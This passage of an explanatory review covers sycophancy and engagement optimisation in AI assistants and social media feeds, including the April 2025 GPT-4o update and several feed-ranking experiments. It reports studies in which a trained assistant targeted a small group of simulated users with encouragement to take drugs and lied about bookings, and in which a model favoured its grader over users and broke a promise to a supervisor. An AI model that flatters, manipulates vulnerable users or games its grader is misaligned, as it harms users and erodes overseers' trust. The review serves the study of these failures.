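Most people don't reward an assistant for encouraging them to take drugs, so Williams and colleagues made only 2% of the simulated users respond well to such encouragement. The assistant learned to recognize those users from clues in their descriptions and encouraged them, while giving the other 98% sensible advice. The standard solution explains why being in a small minority didn't protect them. It applies to each request separately, and a request includes whatever the user has revealed about themselves, so giving most people good advice brings the assistant no reward in its conversations with the rest. Average measures also barely reflect the problem, because even if an assistant went from never harming these users to always harming them, the overall rate of harm would rise by only two percentage points. On standard tests of sycophancy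 and toxicity, the assistant that targeted the 2% looked no different from the original.

The obvious safeguards had limited effect. Adding ordinary safety data, up to three quarters of the training set, reduced the harmful behaviour only a little but improved the test scores. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data stopped the assistant from lying about bookings, but it then relied more on discouraging people from booking, which is harder to catch.

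The study's main weakness is that none of the feedback came from real people. Williams and colleagues argue that a few real users probably do rate assistants this way, and that a few are enough. Their training also looked only one or two exchanges ahead. When they tried up to ten, training became unstable and the harm did not clearly increase, so the experiment doesn't show an assistant slowly reshaping someone's preferences in the way Carroll and colleagues describe in theory.

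Assistants can also adjust to individual users without further training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 existing models a one-paragraph profile of an invented user just before that user's message. Inappropriate agreement, such as endorsing a false claim, rose by 7 percentage points on average, with increases ranging from 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone other than the user made little difference.

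### When software does the grading

Automated graders that apply written principles may be less susceptible to flattery than people, but only if the principles are good. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 attractive values that seemed likely to encourage agreement, including supportiveness and empathy, and had a model write a marking scheme for each. Although nobody mentioned sycophancy, the scheme for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

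They then trained a small model with each scheme, and again with one that favoured the opposite value. After 1,000 steps, the models trained for the values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of cases, and those trained for the opposites in 36.9%. This gap of 3.0 percentage points was up from 0.3 after ten steps and was still growing. But the researchers had chosen these values to find an effect. When they chose 20 values at random, some increased sycophancy and others reduced it. The experiment shows that a kind-sounding instruction can reintroduce flattery, but not how often this happens in commercial training.

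A deeper problem would arise if training taught a model to care about the grader. As long as the grader rewards what users want, a model that serves users and a model that serves the grader behave identically. To tell them apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, changed what models believed. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents in which the grader preferred, for example, single quotation marks in code while users preferred double ones. They trained another copy on documents with the preferences reversed, then checked whose preference each copy followed.

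They applied this method to four stages of an OpenAI o3 training run that didn't include safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, the model sided with the grader over users, and over OpenAI's leadership, more strongly at the end of the run than at the start. Its choices between users and the leadership changed much less.

Another test required the model to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then gave it a task it could complete only by using that tool. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task and the leadership wanted honesty, and 9% of the time when it had learned the reverse. An early version broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively.

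The grader in this run scored code and similar work, so Højmark and colleagues don't show that training on ratings makes a chat assistant seek approval for its own sake. They caution that a model might attend to its grader in coding tasks but much less in conversation. If the same thing happened with a preference model as the grader, the assistant teaching the learner would be aiming for a high score. Its lessons would be good where the preference model could recognize good lessons, but we would have little reason to expect good lessons elsewhere.

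### Misreported and unendorsed preferences

The simulated travellers who gave the assistant a good rating wanted a ticket and wrongly believed they had one, so their rating didn't reflect their preference. The simulated users who wanted encouragement to take drugs knew exactly what they were getting, and their rating accurately reflected what they wanted at that moment. But a real person in their position might not endorse that wish on reflection.

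The learner's thumbs-up for the praise may or may not reflect what they wanted. One way to find out is to point out the mistake and ask them to rate the praise again. If they withdraw the thumbs-up, it did not reflect what they wanted. If they say they suspected a mistake but have had a long day and would rather hear something nice, the rating was accurate, though they might not say the same next week.

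Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters might favour agreement. A rater may share the user's mistake and take the agreeing answer to be correct, so the rating fails to reflect the rater's preference for truth. Or the rater may know better and still prefer the answer that spares the user's feelings. Both can happen even when the rater isn't the user. They conjecture that shared mistakes are a bigger problem when people rate answers to their own questions, because the rater then always shares the user's beliefs. The collections that Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined give this conjecture weak support. When users made mistaken claims about moral or personal matters, votes on Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers to their own questions, favoured the more agreeable answer by 23 percentage points. In Community Alignment, which recruited annotators in five countries to study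 diverse values, the less agreeable answer had a 2-point advantage, but the two collections also differ in many other ways.

Misreporting has fairly practical remedies. A company can show users whether the booking went through, wait a month before asking for a rating, or have a Spanish teacher check the sentence. None of these would change the rating of a learner who knows the sentence is wrong and wants the praise anyway. We can call that rating a fault only if we judge what the learner wanted that evening by something the learner cares about more. The ten-unit example did this implicitly by giving correction twice the weight of reassurance in the value to the learner. If we had measured value by what the learner wanted that evening, it might have equaled the rating.

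Most research on sycophancy can't show which of the two problems is more common. *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the main ways of measuring sycophancy and found that none of the studies it covered measured how people perceive it. The studies typically check whether a model changes its answer or adopts the user's view, often with another model as the judge. Such a test can show that an assistant approved of *soy aburrido*, but someone would have to ask the learner whether they had been fooled.

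## What do developers train on, and what went wrong in April 2025?

The fullest public account of a company training an assistant on its users' approval concerns one update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. After the update, the model flattered users and was more likely to validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. OpenAI published a short explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, within days and a longer one on 2 May. Later that year, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) described how the company had made the decision. The *New York Times* investigation drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

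### What changed in the update

OpenAI usually tests many small adjustments to training separately and then combines them into one model. For the April 2025 update, these included better use of feedback, memory and fresher data, as well as a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI thinks that together they may have made the model sycophantic. It believes the changes weakened its "primary reward signal", which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI did not explain what that signal rewards.

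Changes that each pass testing alone can still fail when combined. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the reward for correcting *soy aburrido* is 1 point higher than the reward for praising it, and that each of three changes reduces this gap by 0.4 points. Tested one at a time, each change leaves correction ahead by 0.6 points, but all three together put praise ahead by 0.2.

Ratings are tempting to train on because users supply so many. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that the outcomes people care about most, such as less regret or steady progress towards a goal, appear late and require follow-up to measure, so training tends to rely on whatever signal is plentiful. A thumbs-down is also informative, since it usually means something went wrong.

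OpenAI's two explanations don't quite agree about how new its use of thumbs ratings was. In April, it described the ratings as a normal part of how it teaches its models and said its mistake was focusing too much on short-term feedback. In May, it described them as an additional signal that the update had introduced. Both could be true if OpenAI had used the ratings in some other way before, but outsiders can't tell from these explanations how long ChatGPT had been learning from them.

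### Why the tests let it through

According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, engineers made many versions of the update, kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety, and ran A/B tests of those with some users. Four employees said that users preferred the answers from one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. Since HH did better on both satisfaction and engagement, it might have been chosen even if nobody had trained it on thumbs ratings.

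OpenAI's other automated tests also generally looked good, but none of the tests it required before a release measured sycophancy. Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022. OpenAI researchers were working on related problems, including emotional reliance, but their work wasn't yet part of the release process.

The staff who try out each new model by hand, in what OpenAI calls a "vibe check", did notice something. OpenAI wrote in May that some of them felt the model was slightly off and some were more concerned about its tone and style, but that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in this testing. According to the newspaper, however, a member of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said the team had reported that HH felt off, and three employees said it had set up a discussion channel about sycophancy. Both accounts can be true if the discussion never reached the formal test results.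 If so, employees had identified the problem, but the company had no procedure that made anyone act on it.

OpenAI released HH because the users who tried it liked it, and later called this "the wrong call". The decision was not obviously foolish. The few employees who disliked the model's manner might have had unusual taste, and a company that regularly overruled its users because of such objections would have its own problems. But OpenAI should have worried that none of its numbers measured what those employees were complaining about. A larger A/B test would have shown more precisely how much users liked HH, which no one disputed.

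The complaints began almost at once. One user asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Test users had liked HH, perhaps because flattery is harder to notice within a single conversation. A Spanish learner who is told their sentence is wonderful has little reason to doubt it until they see strangers online getting the same praise for terrible ideas. Most people may also have gone on liking HH, with OpenAI hearing mainly from those who didn't. Hill and Valentino-DeVries attribute the complaints to OpenAI's "most vocal users", and neither of OpenAI's explanations includes ratings from after the release.

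The episode is good evidence that satisfaction signals can favour a version that serves people poorly, at least in the judgement of the company that collected the signals. It provides little evidence about displacement or erosion, because HH was the default for a few days and nobody asked its users what they wanted from their lives before and after.

### Back to a milder version

Once OpenAI decided to act, it moved quickly. Late on Sunday it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

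After the withdrawal, ChatGPT's default model was still too agreeable, by the description of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. OpenAI had restored a version from late March, known internally as GG, which it described as having "more balanced responses". Altman had just written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI didn't want to go back further because GG was better at mathematics, science and coding than earlier versions.

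HH flattered users so crudely that people caught it in a weekend. GG, which was milder, had been the default for about a month without a comparable outcry, and it became the default again, which makes the quick detection of HH less reassuring. Hill and Valentino-DeVries also found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Case reports can't establish how many of these crises flattery caused, or which version was responsible, but they are a reason not to treat the problem as limited to one weekend.

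OpenAI then changed its release procedure. It promised to consider blocking a release over problems with personality, deception, reliability or hallucination (stating falsehoods as fact), even when A/B tests look good. It added tests for sycophancy, gave more weight to hands-on testing, and planned to let users opt in to early testing and give feedback. It also promised to announce even subtle updates. It had said little about the April update because it expected people to notice little difference.

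A written rule was not enough to prevent this behavior. As Fortune pointed out that week, OpenAI's Model Spec at the time said that sycophancy "erodes trust" and ruled out flattering users or always agreeing with them. OpenAI had written down the right aim but still trained and selected a model that departed from it.

One remedy OpenAI proposed in April, revising its use of feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction", is more doubtful. It helps when people come to see through an assistant, so it would probably have counted against HH, whose flattery users tired of within days. But it still rewards satisfaction, and can make matters worse when people come to want what the assistant offers. In the ten-week example based on the work of Carroll and colleagues, the assistant that translated everything received the higher total rating because the learner stopped caring about Spanish.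 By August, OpenAI was describing a different goal, to measure "real-world usefulness over the long term", though it didn't explain how.

### What developers say they are aiming for

OpenAI and Anthropic now reject engagement as a goal in itself. In August 2025 OpenAI said it cared more about whether people had done what they came for than about time or clicks. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a further commitment to optimize answers for the user's benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". The word "non-beneficial" is reasonable, since an hour of Spanish conversation may be well spent, but someone at OpenAI has to decide which hours are beneficial. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, rules out optimizing for engagement or reliance. Anthropic wants Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, someone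 we go back to because they do us good.

They also agree in opposing flattery. Under OpenAI's reorganized Model Spec of October 2026, GPT should not tell people what it thinks they want to hear, though it may take a side when someone asks it to (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). OpenAI had explained in March that avoiding sycophancy was a default, which users can change, and not a hard rule. Under such a default, a learner could presumably ask for encouragement and no corrections after a long day. That respects the learner's choice, but it gives the least protection to people who knowingly prefer praise.

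On long-term interests, OpenAI has moved closer to reflective endorsement. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), an AI newsletter commentary, quotes the new passages. OpenAI warns against a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" and against one that privately decides what a person really wants. It asks GPT to consider how people might respond if they had relevant information, saw consequences they had overlooked, or had a chance to think. For example, someone about to send an angry email might regret it. GPT can raise that possibility, but it should not treat its guess about what the person will eventually decide as a decision they have already made.

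For the Spanish learner, this would mean that GPT translates the message when asked, and might mention that they had wanted to learn to write such messages themselves. It would not refuse in order to teach them. OpenAI similarly defines its value of human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Anthropic's test is whether a person would, on reflection, endorse their reliance, which would probably lead Claude to do much the same.

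The model needs information about the learner's goal to mention it. The new Spec has a section on using earlier conversations and memories to understand what people intend, which is a sensible way to serve a goal that lasts longer than one evening. But OpenAI found in 2025 that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that models agreed more when they had a profile of the user. The information that lets an assistant remind the learner about the partner's family can also help it predict what the learner would like to hear.

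Mowshowitz also objects that in many of the Spec's new examples, several considerations support the same answer, so the examples don't teach a model what to do when those considerations conflict. An angry email is a fairly easy case, because most people who have sent one have regretted it. It is harder to decide whether to remind a tired adult about verbs for the third time this week, because the reminder may be what they would want on reflection, or it may be nagging.

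Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, from September 2026, focuses on keeping AI under human control. According to *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, a report in *THE Journal* that month, Microsoft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, and wants its models to accept being shut down. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training. These rules would do little about flattery, because an assistant can obey every instruction to stop and still flatter its users.

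### Return visits, subscriptions and advertising

Companies also have to earn money, and OpenAI's growth goals are in tension with some of its stated aims. Nick Turley, who became head of ChatGPT in 2025, told the *New York Times* that OpenAI hired an audience measurement company in early 2023 to track how often people used ChatGPT. Some colleagues objected, because OpenAI had until then judged its success by how impressive its research was. By April 2025, the rate at which people returned to ChatGPT each day or week had become an important measure, and HH did well on it.

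In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which was less validating. Some users found it cold, and many protested again when OpenAI moved to retire GPT-4o in February 2026, as Fortune (2026) reported. According to four employees, Turley told staff in October 2025 that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the safer model wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Customers could by then choose a personality for ChatGPT, such as "candid" or "friendly".

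A company can pursue a growth target without training its model on it, for example by offering faster answers or better image tools, and nothing in the reporting shows that OpenAI rewarded the model for return visits during training. The target matters when someone has to choose between two versions of the model. If the franker version loses daily users, the person choosing has usage data against it and, unless the company also measures frankness, only opinion in its favor. OpenAI was in roughly this position in April 2025.

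How a company charges affects which behaviour is profitable. When customers pay by usage, each extra exchange brings in money. Anderson and colleagues argue that this pricing, together with retention targets, rewards continued interaction even when less would be better for the user. They argue from incentives and don't compare assistants sold in different ways. Under a flat monthly fee, an extra hour of chat uses computing power without adding revenue, so the company has more reason to want people to renew than to chat longer.

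OpenAI regards subscriptions as evidence that its goals are "aligned with yours", since people whom ChatGPT helps will want to keep paying for it. This is largely true of customers who can tell whether it has helped them, but less so of a learner who has lost interest in speaking Spanish and will happily renew for the translation. A subscription reflects what people want when the payment is due, but like a thumbs-up, it can't show how they came to want it.

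Advertising gives companies more reason to hold people's attention, because more use creates more chances to show ads. In December 2025 Altman declared a "code red" and delayed OpenAI's advertising plans so that staff could improve ChatGPT, Fortune (2025) reported. Search Engine Land's *OpenAI hits pause on ChatGPT ads as CEO declares a ‘code red’* adds that the planned improvements included personalization, speed and reliability. But in January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would test ads with some American users, and promised that the ads would not influence ChatGPT's answers. The following month Anthropic said that Claude would stay ad-free, saying that ads create an incentive to maximize how long people stay and how often they return. Staying ad-free removes that incentive, though Anthropic still needs subscribers to renew.

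### What outsiders can check

OpenAI calls the Model Spec "an interface, not an implementation". It describes the behaviour the company wants but not the training meant to produce it. OpenAI usually writes it to be up to three months ahead of its current models. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) acknowledged that those models did "not yet fully reflect" the Spec, and the company said so again in March and October 2026. One reason it gave in March was that training can accidentally teach behaviour that conflicts with the Spec, which is a fair description of what happened with HH.

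Published aims are still useful because they let anyone say that a model has failed by OpenAI's own standard when it praises a plainly wrong sentence. Without a standard, the company could call the praise a matter of style. In March 2026 OpenAI also released a small set of test scenarios that covers as many of the Spec's rules as possible. Researchers can run such tests on a model themselves and see how it responds.

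Outsiders can't see why an assistant behaves as it does. To find out whether a company still trains on user approval, they would need to know which signals make up the reward, how much each one counts, and how the company weighs user ratings and return visits when it picks a version to release. OpenAI disclosed the reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings only after the April 2025 update had failed, and the role of daily return rates became public because employees talked to reporters. OpenAI has since said it changed how it uses feedback, but it has not published the old or new weights.

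Two companies with identical written principles could train their assistants differently. One might score answers mostly against those principles, while the other might rely mostly on ratings and use the principles to catch the worst answers. The two assistants might behave alike on a short public test but differ over months of use, when small biases in the reward have had time to affect what people do.

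### Has sycophancy fallen since 2025?

Blatant flattery has probably declined, at least in ChatGPT. OpenAI said in August 2025 that GPT-5 was less sycophantic than its earlier models, as Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* noted. OpenAI's launch announcement reported that sycophantic replies fell from 14.5% to under 6% on questions designed to provoke them. The rate in ordinary conversation could be much lower, because most people aren't trying to provoke flattery.

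Outside tests from the same year point in the same direction, although they dealt with mental health rather than agreement in general. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Common Sense Media, which reviews technology for families, worked with psychiatrists at Stanford University to compare GPT-5 with GPT-4o. GPT-5 was better at recognizing mental health problems and gave more specific advice, but it could not detect harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. An MIT lab also found that GPT-5 was much better in simulated crises but still weak in responding to people who felt addicted to chatbots. Both weaknesses concern effects that develop over time, which is where we would expect displacement or erosion to appear.

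OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5 several times. When the company ran its Model Spec scenarios on successive models in March 2026, newer ones generally complied better. OpenAI takes this as a real improvement, but notes that the comparison slightly favours newer models because older ones were tested against rules written after their release.

Other evidence suggests that progress varies between companies and models. The user profiles that Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested affected GPT-4o Mini far more than Claude 4.6 Opus, though some of that difference may be because GPT-4o Mini is a small model from 2024. Anderson and colleagues still describe assistants as endorsing questionable framings far more often than people do, but they rely on research from 2025 and report no new measurements, so they can't show whether the gap between assistants and people has narrowed since.

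Almost all of these tests check whether the model agrees with something it should question. An assistant that politely corrected *soy aburrido* could pass every one of them, even if it then offered to write the rest of the message for the learner.

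## What does engagement ranking on social media show?

An assistant that passes every test for flattery could still change how someone spends their time over a year. Social media has been optimized for engagement for much longer than assistants have. In 2016, Twitter (now X) introduced an algorithm to choose and order posts. Such algorithms predict which posts a person will click, watch, like or reply to, and put those first. Researchers have since compared the resulting feeds with what people say they want, and randomly assigned people to different feeds for weeks or months.

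### How a longer visit can be worth less

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) starts with a party guest who absent-mindedly finishes a bowl of chips. The host concludes that the guest wants more and refills the bowl. The guest finishes that too, and later regrets eating so much. The host has relied on revealed preference, the assumption that what people do shows what they want. The platform in the paper's model makes the same mistake, because it aims to make visits worthwhile but can observe only how long people stay.

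In the model, each user has two selves. The impulsive self moves on to the next item whenever the current one entertains it. The reflective self decides whether to visit at all, and would leave once it has had enough, but it gets control only when an item fails to entertain the impulsive self. Kleinberg and colleagues treat the reflective self's judgement as what the user really wants. Four quantities determine what happens:

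- $p$, or "moreishness", is the probability that an item keeps the impulsive self scrolling.
- $q$, or span, is the probability after each item that the reflective self still wants more.
- $v$ is the average value of an item to the reflective self while it still wants more.
- $W$ is the value of whatever else the user could do in the time an item takes.

The reflective self wants $1/(1-q)$ items on average and gains $v-W$ from each. After that the impulsive self may carry on for a while, and every extra item costs the user $W$. If the user visits, the expected value of the visit, $S$, and its expected length, $T$, are

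$$S=\frac{v-W}{1-q}-\frac{pW}{1-p},\qquad T=\frac{1}{1-q}+\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

If $S$ would be negative, the user stays away.

Suppose the Spanish learner opens a video app to watch cooks from the partner's country. With $v=2$, $W=1$ and $q=0.8$, they want to watch five videos on average. The platform then makes its videos more moreish and changes nothing else.

| Moreishness, $p$ | Videos watched | Value of the visit to the learner |
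|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 5/6 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 (stays away) |

The platform sees only the middle column, where every change looks like an improvement until the learner suddenly deletes the app. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the setting that produces the longest visits is worth nothing to the user.

Better videos can produce the same figures, so session length is not enough to tell the two cases apart. If moreishness stays at zero and $q$ rises to 8/9, the learner also watches nine videos but wants all nine, and the visit is worth 9 instead of 1.

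Moreishness can also come with value, since a funny cook may hold the learner's attention and teach them more. If each video's value rises with moreishness, say as $v=2+0.8p$, the visit's value rises from 5 to 6 as $p$ goes from zero to a half. It then falls, reaching zero by the time the learner is watching between 13 and 14 videos. For some material the impulsive self hardly matters. On their conference poster, Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that the calculus tutorial with the most views might be the best one.

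The reflective self's values never change in this model, so it can represent displacement, such as watching cookery videos on an evening meant for Spanish practice, but not erosion. The model also assumes that people correctly foresee how long they will stay, which is why they eventually quit.

### What Twitter promoted and what people wanted

To find out whether a real feed departs from what people want, researchers have to separate the algorithm's choices from the user's own, since someone who sees a lot of angry posts may have chosen to follow angry people. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) did this in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. For each of 806 American users in February 2023, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants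 then rated the tweets in random order, without seeing which set each came from, and said whether they wanted to be shown tweets like each one.

The tweets chosen by the algorithm expressed more anger than the chronological ones, by 0.47 standard deviations overall and 0.75 among political tweets. They also expressed more hostility towards the other political side (0.24) and left readers feeling somewhat worse about that side (0.17), but slightly happier overall.

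Overall, people slightly preferred the algorithm's choices, by 0.06 standard deviations, but among political tweets they preferred the chronological ones, by 0.18 standard deviations. Twitter's internal experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm, so in politics the feed held people's attention with tweets they wanted less than the chronological ones. Both differences are modest, and the overall result favours the algorithm. If most of its picks had been tweets that people read but didn't want, we would expect them to have said so when asked about the tweets one by one.

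In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) looked at values instead of individual tweets. In September and October 2024, they surveyed 715 active American users of X about 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition and security. They used a language model to identify the values expressed in posts from the accounts each person followed, then compared people's own ranking of the values with how strongly the algorithm promoted posts expressing them.

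People tended to follow accounts whose posts expressed values like their own. The average rank correlation between the two sets of values was 0.30, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship, and it did not differ by party. The correlation between people's values and those in the posts the algorithm promoted from the same accounts was −0.15. This correlation did differ by party, as did the posts people reacted to.

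| Correlation with the user's stated values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts the algorithm promoted | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Posts the user reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts the user liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts the user replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

In a second study, the correlation with promoted posts was again negative for Democrats (−0.20) but slightly positive for Republicans (0.04). So the finding that X's feed conflicts with its users' values is fairly well supported for Democrats but doubtful for Republicans.

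Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are responsible. People often reply in order to argue, and code that Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. If Democrats argue with posts they dislike, the algorithm may learn to show them more such posts. This explanation is plausible but untested. Replies made up only 6.8% of reactions, and the data on individual reactions came from just 149 people.

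Likes and reposts matched people's values about as well as their choice of accounts did, so engagement reveals a good deal about what people care about. The correlations don't support the broad claim in the university's own account, Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. A platform that gave more weight to reposts and less to replies might produce a much better feed without asking its users anything.

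### Asking people what they want to see

Milli and colleagues also tried ranking tweets by how much people said they wanted to see them. Each participant had rated about twenty tweets, and the researchers built a new feed from the ten that participant rated highest. The tweets in this feed were happier, less angry and less partisan than those in the algorithm's feed.

A drawback of the new feed was that it became less partisan almost entirely by showing fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents. It contained fewer attacks on the reader's own side, but about as many on the other side. People who chose their own tweets apparently removed the insults aimed at them. This problem largely went away when the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets. They had only twenty tweets per person, half of them picked for engagement, and polite tweets from opponents may have been scarce.

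Asking people about their values instead of about single posts runs a similar risk. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) let people set how much weight their feed gave each value. In experiments with 141 and 250 participants, people built feeds that matched their values and differed substantially from the existing ones. According to Stanford HAI, Epstein has warned that this kind of re-ranking could do little more than echo people's tastes.

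What people enjoy and what they think is worth their time can also differ. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* compared recommendations based on what people actually wanted with those based on what they ideally wanted. People were more likely to choose the first kind and enjoyed it more, but they felt their time was less well spent and were less willing to pay for the service or use it again. A company would therefore have picked a different algorithm depending on whether it asked users if they enjoyed the recommendations or if they were a good use of their time.

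The largest test so far gives little reason to hope that people who try a feed designed to be good for them will come to prefer it. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 9,386 people to their usual feeds or to one of five alternatives on Facebook, Reddit and X, for up to six months around the 2024 US election. The alternatives promoted content such as constructive comments, reliable news, or posts that would appeal to both parties. They narrowed the gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and the other by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. Time on Facebook and Reddit fell by less than half a minute a day, and time on X rose by about a third of a minute.

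People's reported experiences got slightly worse, though, by 0.04 standard deviations. This was mainly due to two of the alternatives, one that added news and another that showed posts challenging political stereotypes. The news alternative was also one of the two that clearly reduced hostility, so a modest benefit to society came with a small loss of satisfaction. Similarly, a learner might get more from being corrected but like it less. The rise in time on X also suggests that its own algorithm wasn't especially good at holding people's attention, so companies may have more room to change their feeds than they fear.

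### Changed opinions and changed ends

The feeds that Stray and colleagues designed slightly changed how people felt about the two parties. In *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of whether a platform's own algorithm also changes its users' opinions. In the summer of 2023, they paid 4,965 American users of X to spend about seven weeks on a randomly assigned feed, either algorithmic or chronological. About a quarter had already been using the chronological feed, so the experiment switched the algorithm on for some people and off for others.

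Switching on engagement ranking moved people's opinions in a conservative direction. People were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans stress, such as immigration and crime, and 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable. They were 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. The change seems to have happened mostly among Republicans and independents. People's party identification, dislike of the other party and well-being did not change.

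Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. Gauthier and colleagues think this is because the algorithm had already influenced whom people followed. Those who tried it began following more conservative activists, and by the end, posts by conservative accounts would have been 60% more common in their chronological feeds. Someone who later turns the algorithm off still follows those accounts. But people who had chosen the chronological feed may also have differed from the rest in ways the researchers couldn't measure, such as wanting more control.

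This complicates the two audits. Both used followed accounts as a record of people's deliberate choices, but the algorithm may have influenced which accounts they followed. As Milli and colleagues acknowledge, the comparison could therefore miss some of the algorithm's long-term effects.

People can change their opinions without changing their ends. Someone can think less of Zelensky in September than in July and still want the same thing, such as a quick and fair end to the war. Priorities are closer to ends, because they concern what matters most. But a person who moves crime up the list may still want both safe streets and good schools, and simply believe that crime has become the bigger threat. That belief might be right, or it might be wrong, in which case the feed has misinformed them. Gauthier and colleagues studied political attitudes and didn't test whether ends eroded, and seven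 weeks would be a short time for that to happen.

A 2024 experiment on Bluesky, a smaller network that lets outsiders build their own feeds, found changes in users' perceptions but not in their behaviour. The psychologist William Brady and colleagues assigned 2,000 Americans to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the election, according to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment*. The feed ranked by engagement contained roughly 37% more moral outrage and political content than a chronological feed before the election and nearly 80% more after it. Its users came to see their network as more hostile to the other party and underestimated how inappropriate other people found toxic posts.

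In the long run, someone who thinks everybody tolerates abuse might come to tolerate it too. But the engagement feed didn't significantly change what people posted, liked or shared. After the election, people with the engagement feed also enjoyed Bluesky less than people whose feed limited the most extreme users, which is another reason not to treat engagement and satisfaction as the same thing.

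### Paying to be stopped

There is better evidence for displacement than for erosion. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) describes a 2020 experiment with about 2,000 American adults, whose phones recorded the time they spent on social media, YouTube and web browsers. Some participants could set daily time limits that took effect the next day and blocked an app once its time ran out. Of these participants, 89% chose to set limits, and average use across the whole group fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. On average, the group was willing to pay $4.20 to keep the feature for three more weeks.

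People who pay to have an app blocked evidently have a goal that they don't expect to act on when the time comes. Paying is a clearer sign of displacement than complaining, because people can complain without spending money.

Other participants received $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks, and they cut it by 56 minutes a day. Six weeks after the payments stopped, they were still using the apps for 12 minutes a day less than everyone else, which suggests that part of their earlier use had been habit. Allcott and colleagues combined these results in an economic model and estimated that people would use social media 31% less without self-control problems. These problems accounted for less than ten minutes of use a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%.

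The 31% is a model estimate based on volunteers whom the researchers guided through setting their limits. It matches the two selves of Kleinberg and colleagues well, except that *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2022), the original report, found that people were partly unaware of their self-control problems. In the earlier table, the learner quits because they correctly foresee that a visit will leave them worse off. If they always expected to watch five videos and leave, they would keep coming back, and the platform would never get the warning that comes from losing a user.

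People can use something too much and still be glad it exists. In the study by Allcott and colleagues, about 42% of participants did not want to change how much they used their phones. Participants who were paid to cut back reported only slightly better well-being, by 0.09 standard deviations, and the gain from limits was too small to distinguish from zero. Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cost American users about $20 billion a year, and they cite estimates that a single platform can be worth between $50 billion and $300 billion a year to those users.

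A weakness of those larger figures is that the usual method asks how much one person would need to be paid to give up an account while everyone else keeps theirs. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) points out that being the only one of your friends without TikTok is unpleasant in itself, so the answers partly measure the wish to avoid being left out. In experiments with American college students, TikTok and Instagram had positive value by the usual method but negative value once the researchers counted the harm to people without accounts. Students without accounts would have paid $67 for others to deactivate TikTok and $39 for them to deactivate Instagram, according to the Becker Friedman Institute's *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*.

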